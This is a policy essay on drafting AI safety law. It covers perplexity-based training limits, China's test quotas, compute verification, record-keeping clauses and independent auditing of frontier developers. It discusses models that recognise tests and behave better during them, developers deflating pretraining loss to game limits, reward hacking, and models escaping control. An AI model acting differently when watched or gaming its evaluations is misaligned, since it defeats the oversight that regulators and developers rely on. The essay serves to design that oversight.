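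Some things are hard to see even from inside a company. Two companies could hold the same safety meeting before a release and keep identical minutes, even if the head of safety can stop the release at one and everyone at the other knows the date is fixed. No log shows how a model will behave when it has more tools and less supervision, either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

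Statutes often refer to things that nobody can see and leave someone else to work out how to measure them. The testing clause does this with "dangerous capabilities". Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) uses the same phrase as an example of a term that is hard to put into practice, and warns policymakers not to expect uniform results without clear guidance. The usual solution is to require a visible proxy, such as a published test score or a signed policy. A proxy makes compliance easier to check but can make the model less safe.

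### When rewarding visible work reduces safety

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for instance, can lead them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing. A weaker reward, or none, may produce better work overall.

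In a version for an AI developer, with invented numbers, the company might split its effort between measured work, such as filling in a standard test report, and unmeasured work, such as looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. A unit of unmeasured work adds 1 to safety, and a unit of measured work adds 0.3. Total effort *e* costs the company *e*²/2, so the next unit costs about *e*. The company works until the next unit costs as much as it is worth.

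Even without a law, unmeasured work is worth 4 a unit to the company, perhaps because it prevents embarrassing failures, while measured work is worth nothing. The company therefore does 4 units of unmeasured work, and safety is 4.

Now suppose the law makes measured work worth 6 a unit, say by protecting developers with long test reports from lawsuits. An hour on the report now benefits the company more than an hour looking for unknown dangers, so it does 6 units of measured work and nothing else. Safety is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The company works harder than before and produces longer test reports, but safety has fallen by more than half.

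If the law only requires 1 unit of measured work and doesn't reward more, the company still stops at 4 units in total, 1 measured and 3 unmeasured. Safety is then 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, so the loss is much smaller. This is a reason for drafters to prefer a modest fixed duty to a large reward for a high score.

The result depends on several assumptions, and each can fail.

The two kinds of work may support each other. A log of every test is measured work, but it also helps engineers find problems. Suppose 1 unit of logging makes each unit of unmeasured work contribute 1.5 to safety instead of 1. Safety is then 3 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 4.8, higher than without the law. With these numbers, the law increases safety if logging makes the unmeasured work more than about 23% more effective.

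The two kinds of work may also draw on different people. If a company hires compliance staff to write the reports and its engineers carry on as before, the cost of one kind of work doesn't depend on the amount of the other. The company then does 6 units of measured work and 4 of unmeasured work, and safety rises to 5.8. This separation is less likely in AI safety, where the person best able to write the report is often the one who should be running the next test.

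The measured work may itself improve safety. If each unit of it contributed more than two-thirds of a unit to safety, 6 units would contribute more than the 4 units of unmeasured work they replaced.

Most importantly, some companies may be doing no unmeasured work. For a careless developer that places no value on such work, safety is 0 without a law, 0.3 with the fixed duty and 1.8 with the large reward. The large reward therefore increases safety at a careless company, even though it reduces safety at a careful one. If a catastrophe is most likely to come from the least careful developer, a legislature might reasonably accept some loss of safety at the others.

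### Perplexity as a limit on capability

A good yardstick would be a single number that is hard to fake and tracks what the legislature cares about. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposes perplexity as a yardstick for general capability and argues that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. To score the model, the developer takes text it has never seen, finds the probability *p* it gave to each token that came next, and averages −ln *p*. That average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between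 two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on unseen text from its own codebase. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of 2.47, 2.14 and 2.08. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

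Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate of about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

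Pachocki was addressing developers, but a legislature could copy the idea. The number is available before reinforcement learning (later training with rewards), so it gives an early warning. It also keeps falling after a model has reached full marks on ordinary tests. However, an outsider can't calculate it from a public chatbot and would need the developer's cooperation, because the public never gets the raw pretrained model.

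Loss per token can be misleading when comparing companies' models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second model wrongly looks much more capable. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. The models also have to be tested on the same text, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily.

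Cheating is harder to deal with. Under a limit, a company gains by making its model look worse, so memorizing the regulator's text wouldn't help. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that can't output the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. A smaller change would be harder to notice. If a developer lowered the model's probability for 1% of tokens from one-half to one-thousandth, the loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 500, or about 0.06, which is twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. Catching this would take technical auditors who can read the training code and data.

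Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praises the disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of the figures. The capability scores in those figures come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

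| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss can only be compared between models from the same company, because the two companies measure it on different data and in different units, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes. Even so, the table weakens the case for a legal limit on loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different scores, because reinforcement learning improved the later models. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that AI laws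 relied on pretraining while companies were turning to other ways of improving their models.

Kaplan also thinks pretraining loss is too easy to distort. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse, whereas to lower its capability score it would have to sell a worse product or lie. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers toward smaller raw models with much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize it instead of doing the task. Kaplan concedes, in the measure's favor, that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

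Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be bound by any common limit, so it has a stake in this debate. But the losses that OpenAI published support Kaplan's point that a limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, and Pachocki also listed advances outside pretraining among the problems. The warning that a limit would push developers toward riskier training rests on Anthropic's own audits and experience, which outsiders can't easily check. Larsen and colleagues accept that the limit is incomplete and can be gamed, but still think it would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party ran it. A statute could more safely require developers to report the loss to a regulator, along with a capability score for the finished model. Developers would have much less reason to distort the loss under a reporting duty than under a limit.

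### China's test quotas

China's security standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numbers for the tests themselves, which American legislatures have avoided doing. It took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies use it to prepare for the security review that a public chatbot needs before launch. Its quotas date back to a 2024 technical document, TC260-003.

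| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | refuses at most 5% |

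The last two quotas work well together. A company could pass a refusal test with a model that refuses everything, but that model would fail on the questions it should answer. A drafter who sets any numerical target should look for a second one that blocks the easiest way to meet the first.

The standard has two weaknesses as a template for frontier safety rules. First, most of its 31 risks concern what a chatbot says, including political content that the state forbids, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A percentage pass mark suits those harms better than extreme ones. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, even if those answers are working instructions for a nerve agent. Second, the company assembles its own question bank, so a score of 95% may reflect a safe model or easy questions. An inspector would have to read the questions to tell which.

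Public evidence on how companies meet the quotas is thin and mostly anecdotal. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024, when the earlier document applied, that officials were also testing models themselves. An employee of one company said it had failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed after months of guessing and adjusting. A developer at another company said models had to answer during the official tests, but nobody was watching once they went live, and some then refused every question about Xi Jinping. If that is right, meeting the limit on refusals during a test did not show how a model would behave after release.

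### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers began to expose the fraud when they measured cars' emissions with portable equipment on ordinary roads.

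With AI, nobody has to install the software. A model that has read a great deal about AI testing can notice that a task looks artificial, and training may have taught it that caution pays in such situations. A clean test then means less. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would do something harmful in real use, and that a test reveals such a model 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model is harmful falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If the model usually recognizes the test, so that the test reveals it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. The regulator has learned almost nothing, though the test report looks the same. (These figures are invented.)

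Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues had models rate transcripts from both. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, and humans did somewhat better.

Test awareness can make a safety score hard to interpret, as Anthropic's figures from December 2026 show. Kaplan reported automated audits of four models that went through later training together, as 机器之心 describes. A lower score means less misaligned behavior. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the most capable, at 2.67. Kaplan offers this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining makes alignment easier. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was in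 a test, so its better result may reflect better behavior, better recognition of the audit or both, and the scores alone can't separate them. Pachocki expects test awareness to keep increasing.

A law that requires a passing score would reward a model for recognizing the test, even if the developer never intended that. One way to check for this is to compare the model's behavior in real use with its test results. A large gap would be a reason for the regulator to stop relying on the test. This comparison also has limits, because a model may meet the truly dangerous situation only once.

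### Checking how developers use computing power

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that verification limits what any regime for AI development can achieve. He compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and weigh uranium, and satellites and seismic sensors can pick up other signs of a nuclear program. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to verify, because anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, the methods are public, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like forecasting the weather. He concludes that AI can have no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

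Researchers who work on verifying compute use disagree about how easily the largest projects could be hidden. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are detectable and countable, and that very few companies make the advanced ones. The arithmetic partly supports them. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, which means a large data center and a large electricity bill. Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take only about 2,000 chips over the same 90 days and would be much easier to overlook.

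Finding the building doesn't show what the chips inside it are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about every training run to show where each snapshot came from, and inspectors would check the snapshots on a sample of chips against those records. Authorities would also track chip sales to prevent hidden stockpiles. The sample can be small. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips held a snapshot that revealed it, inspecting 300 chips at random would find at least one about 95% of the time, however many chips the developer had. But a legislature couldn't require this until chips had the necessary firmware.

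Better training methods are strengthening Koonin's argument. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which also weakens that figure as a trigger. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. But he adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A developer's total use is therefore easier to verify than the size of one run, and is probably a better measure of how fast the developer is moving.

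Koonin's argument is strongest against an international limit. An American regulator can't inspect an undeclared data center abroad, and Koonin expects governments to break agreements that reduce their military advantage. His argument is weaker against a domestic duty on a few known companies. He warns that a developer could move to escape supervision, but the EU's duties apply to companies that offer a model in the EU, so a developer that wanted to keep its European customers could not avoid them by moving its headquarters.

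He also supports such a duty. He doubts that compulsory safety tests before release would work, but he would require American frontier developers to document their models' capabilities, safety evaluations, attack tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to those records. He warns that such requirements can turn into "compliance theater".

### The testing clause with records

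The management version of the testing clause ends by telling the developer to "keep records that show it did". A developer could satisfy that with a one-page memo. The drafter can replace those words with these:

> For each test for dangerous capabilities, the developer must log the date, the model version, every input and output, and any tools or extra training it gave the model. It must also log every change to a safeguard or containment control, and every failure it detects. At the end of each day, it must send the regulator a digital fingerprint of that day's logs and of each model it tested. It must store the logs and those models securely for two years, and let the regulator's appointee read any log and repeat any test. Before each release, a named officer must sign a statement listing every test result that required a safeguard and the safeguard the developer applied. Every three months,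 the developer must compare a random sample of each model's real use with its test results, and report any large difference. It must also report how much computing power it used for training, for other research and for serving customers, and attach the bills supporting these figures.

A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different string. The regulator can hold fingerprints without holding trade secrets, and can later use them to check that the developer hasn't rewritten a log. Comparing fingerprints of the weights also shows whether the developer released the same model that it tested.

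| Duty | What an inspector could find | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests in the framework | a bad result that the developer left out of its report | a test that the developer never logged |
| Apply the safeguards | a filter that the developer switched off after release | whether the filter will stop a new kind of attack |
| Contain the model | a logged escape missing from the monthly summary | an escape that no control detected |
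| Compare tests with real use | a model that behaves well mainly in tests | conduct in situations that have not arisen yet |
| Report computing power | a large amount of use that the bills don't explain | what an experiment was for |

A careful engineering team would want most of these records anyway, so they are more likely to support the unmeasured work than to replace it. The exception is the officer's statement, which adds little to safety by itself but gives the officer a strong reason to read the results before signing.

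The clause has drawbacks. Stored copies of dangerous models could be stolen, so two years may be too long to keep the most capable ones. Sampling real use means looking at customers' conversations, so the statute should require the developer to remove names and report only totals. A developer that runs thousands of tests a month would also produce far more text than a small agency could read, and an inspector could open the wrong logs. A regulator that stores fingerprints but never asks for the files behind them would be engaging in the theater that Koonin describes.

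## Who does the checking, and with what access

Someone has to inspect the logs that the testing clause requires. A government agency could use its own staff, but most people who can test a frontier model work elsewhere, so recent proposals mostly rely on outside auditors, whom legislators also call evaluators or assessors. The drafter must then decide who appoints the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and who may read the report.

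If the statute leaves these choices open, the developer will probably hire and pay an auditor it likes, decide what to show and keep the report. Most auditing already works much like this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) could not name a market in which anyone other than the audited company hired the auditor. They then tested the effect of having someone else do the hiring.

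### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

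The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
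- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also ran backchecks at some plants audited under the old rules. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false number attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant in compliance.

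The new rules cut that figure by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator, which threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. Honest reports changed a plant's behavior only when they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

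The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules also depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them, and backchecks would do little if auditors still wanted a reputation for leniency to win the next contract.

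### A handful of companies and few auditors

A hypothetical example shows how the same incentives would affect an AI auditor. Suppose an auditor has three clients, each worth $3 million in future profit. A harsh but honest report brings a 50% chance of losing the client it covers, an expected loss of $1.5 million. A soft report brings a 10% chance that someone exposes it and the auditor loses all three clients, an expected loss of $0.9 million, so the soft report is the better business decision. If backchecks raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected loss from a soft report rises to $1.8 million, and the honest report becomes the better decision. If a regulator assigns the auditors, so that they can't lose a client over a harsh report, the honest report is better even if the chance of exposure stays at 10%.

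Central payment should work as well for AI as for textile plants, since it does not depend on the number of companies or auditors. Random assignment is harder to copy because there are fewer of both. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the United States has perhaps five to ten frontier developers and very few organizations that could audit one properly. If only three auditors were available and two had worked for the developer before, a random draw would probably pick one of those two. Auditors would also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated businesses, such as those where auditors have to learn a company's books.

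They add that auditors in a small market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that American experience suggests concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

Backchecks need some redesign. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but two teams that test a model for bioweapons skill can honestly disagree because one is better at getting the model to show what it can do. A second team should therefore rerun some of the auditor's tests exactly as the log records them, which would expose invented results. It should then try to get more out of the model than the auditor did, to find out whether the original testing was too weak.

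With so few developers, the second team should also sample individual test results from every report, rather than whole reports. One-fifth of six yearly reports is about one report, so most auditors would go unchecked in any given year. If a report contains 50 test results and the auditor has falsified 5 of them, a random check of 10 results would include at least one false one about 69% of the time.

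The emissions result applies least well to AI developers, because Gujarat's regulator already punished the worst polluters and the plants knew it. An accurate audit of an AI developer will change little if the agency that receives it has no power to act or never uses that power.

### What the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels by what it lets them do.

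| Access | What the auditor gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | sends the model inputs and reads its outputs | test scores, attempts to get around safeguards by hand |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as how likely the model thought each possible word was | more efficient searches for failures |
| White-box | the weights, the activity inside the model, and the ability to train it further | stronger attacks, interpretability research, a search for hidden abilities |
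| Outside-the-box | code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | tracing a problem to its cause, choosing better tests |

An auditor with only black-box access has to guess which inputs might cause problems, and can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether a model that refuses to discuss pathogens still contains that knowledge, which matters because someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

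The last row includes tests that the developer ran and never mentioned. An auditor can't discover these by studying the model itself. The auditor needs the company's records, and probably a private conversation with the people who ran the tests.

Companies have argued for less access. In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was then drafting the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

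*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more respectable case for black-box testing as a minimum, pointing out that it works on any kind of model, that auditors can easily repeat it, and that it produces evidence about the actual system rather than the company's description of it. The paper also contends that the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now that models often recognize a test.

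*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), led by Miles Brundage of the auditing group AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of access that a statute could use. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second level, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

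A law can require every auditor to state the level it reached, and let the regulator raise the minimum later. Requiring the fourth level today would repeat the EU's mistake with robust marking.

At the second level, auditors look at the whole company, which is worth the extra effort. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if the developer never offers it to customers, and that risk also depends on computer security and how managers make decisions. An auditor whose contract covered only released products would have had no reason to look at the unreleased model that helped to break into Hugging Face.

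### Illinois, Congress and California

| | Status | Developers covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | law; audits from January 1, 2028 | a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act | introduced in the House in July 2026 | those with substantial spending on AI research | independent audits under national standards |
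| California AB 1 | introduced in December 2026 | those spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research | evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company |

Of the three, only Illinois makes audits a binding duty. Its Act limits who may serve as auditor, but Gujarat already had rules of that kind when 29% of readings were false. If the developer can choose among the eligible firms and pay the auditor directly, the auditor still has a reason to please it. The audit's narrow scope is another weakness, because a developer whose framework requires little would probably pass as long as it followed that framework.

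A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra that November. An auditor who visited once a year could spend much of the visit on models the company had already replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding expire when its assumptions stop holding, and that auditors conduct a new review after any major release or serious incident.

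The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan bill that draws on a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). When auditors are scarce, a single national standard would spare them from auditing the same company three times under three state laws, but any weakness in the standard would apply nationwide.

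Someone also has to enforce the standards on auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator could also revoke accreditation, so that power achieves little unless somebody also checks the auditors' work.

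California started by setting rules for auditors. SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and sets standards for "independent verification organizations." A second new law creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write two sets of standards, one for whether a system complies with California law and one for whether it goes well beyond the minimum. The distinction is useful to drafters because an auditor who checks only for compliance has no reason to mention that a lawful safeguard is a poor one.

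AB 1 would attach a duty to these standards. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill she introduced on December 7, describes it as a way to strengthen SB 53. Large developers would have to accept embedded evaluators, assigned by the state to work inside the company. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The bill would widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the recent cases in which developers lost control of their models, and would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. According to Mowshowitz, it would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations. He strongly endorses the bill and expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems.

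State assignment of evaluators is the first of Gujarat's reforms and the main reason to prefer AB 1's design to an ordinary yearly audit. It would achieve much less if a developer could still negotiate the evaluator's fee, so the money should also pass through the state. The bill also lets the state act on the evaluators' findings. Newsweek reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because they faced a similar threat.

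Embedded evaluators who share an office with engineers for years will come to like some of them and see problems their way, and assignment doesn't prevent this. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests, though their own results show that better incentives can improve reporting considerably. Rotating evaluators helps, but each replacement starts without knowing the company. Evaluators also need expertise, which being on site doesn't replace, as the Department of Agriculture's meat inspectors showed.

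### The assessors already inside

Two developers have given outsiders access without a law requiring it. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

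OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In October, METR reported that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents that public documents had not shown.

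The terms on publication matter as much as the access. A company without a veto over a report can still limit what readers learn by redacting it, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Those cuts may all have been justified, but readers can't tell. Delay can be just as effective, because models change so quickly that a report published four months late may describe one that few people still use. A statute can address both problems by giving the regulator the full text immediately and letting the company contest only what the public sees.

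Both companies also chose their own assessors and negotiated the terms, and either could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. That doesn't make the assessors dishonest, and METR has published findings that were awkward for OpenAI and still works with the company. But in Gujarat the same auditors behaved differently under different rules, and a legislature shouldn't design a system that works only while the assessors are unusually principled.

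The field is also very small. METR works inside both companies, so it has confidential information about two direct rivals. Three of OpenAI's four assessors employ people who helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends more work for organizations like theirs. Its recommendations may still be right, but legislators should know who made them.

### Cost, secrecy, shortage and false reassurance

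Companies will object to the cost first. If ten evaluators cost $500,000 each (an invented figure), a developer would pay $5 million a year. That is 5% of research spending for the smallest company that AB 1's strongest duties would cover, and 0.1% for one that spends $5 billion. A fee that rises with research spending would resolve most of this objection. Delay is harder to price, and a developer could lose far more than $5 million while waiting for an auditor to finish. By a tentative estimate, Gujarat's reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but nobody can do the same calculation for catastrophes that haven't happened.

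Developers also worry about trade secrets and theft, with good reason, since every person who can reach the weights is someone else a spy could bribe or hack. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that removes much of the risk, in which the auditor runs whatever tests it likes on the developer's own machines but can't copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues add that a few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. Giving six more people access also adds little to the risk at a company where hundreds of employees have similar access. However, a regulator that collects full reports from every developer becomes an attractive target.

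The shortage of auditors is the most serious practical objection. At METR's current six people per company, five to ten developers would need 30 to 60 auditors, plus a second team for the backchecks. That is not many people, and more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson. But many of the best candidates work for the developers, which pay very well. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. That would protect independence but make the shortage worse. Until the pool grows, a drafter might require the waiting period only for moves between an auditor and a company it audits, and let small specialist groups work together on one audit.

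An audit can also give false reassurance, for example when a developer advertises a clean report based on a few hundred queries. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods it used. The report should therefore state both, along with anything the auditor asked for and didn't get. A legislature should hesitate to treat a clean audit as a defense in court, because that would make a lenient auditor even more valuable to the company.

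Even an honest expert who has the weights and logs and works alongside the safety team may miss a danger that nobody has thought of. An audit mainly catches companies that break their promises or hide bad results, which is worth doing but falls short of showing that a model is safe.

### The testing clause with an auditor

The records provision lets "the regulator's appointee" read any log and repeat any test. The drafter can now say who that is:

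> The regulator must appoint an independent auditor for each covered developer, drawn by lot from qualified auditors that have had no financial tie to that developer for two years. The appointment lasts two years, and the same auditor may not serve twice in a row. The regulator pays the auditor from a fund, into which the developer must pay a fee that the regulator sets according to the developer's research spending. On the developer's machines, the auditor may test any model, with or without its safeguards, and may train a copy further to look for hidden abilities. It may read logs, training records and internal test results, and interview staff in private. Every three months, the auditor must send the regulator a full report that states what access it had and what the developer refused. It must report a serious breach within 24 hours. The developer may correct errors of fact but may not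 delay the report or otherwise change it. The regulator must publish the report within 60 days, removing only trade secrets and details that would endanger security, and describing in general terms what it removed. Each year, a separate team that never audits developers must repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests.

| Choice | Under the clause | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | the regulator, by lot | only one or two auditors qualify |
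| Who pays | the developer, through a fund | the developer offers the auditor's staff jobs |
| What the auditor sees | models, records and staff | people say in meetings what they won't write down |
| Who reads the report | the regulator in full, the public in part | the regulator removes too much, to avoid a fight |

The lottery is the part most likely to fail. If fewer than three auditors qualify for a developer, the statute should let the regulator use its own staff or borrow experts from a university or an allied government. The waiting period covers the auditing organization but not its employees, so the statute should also bar individual auditors from joining the developer for a year after they leave the organization.

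Without the separate team, nobody would know whether the first auditor had run the tests. It is also the part a legislature will be most tempted to cut, because it looks like paying twice for the same work.

The clause doesn't let the auditor stop a release. An auditor who finds that a developer has ignored its own framework can only tell the regulator. So far, the regulator can order another test or safeguard, but it can't order the developer to delay the release.

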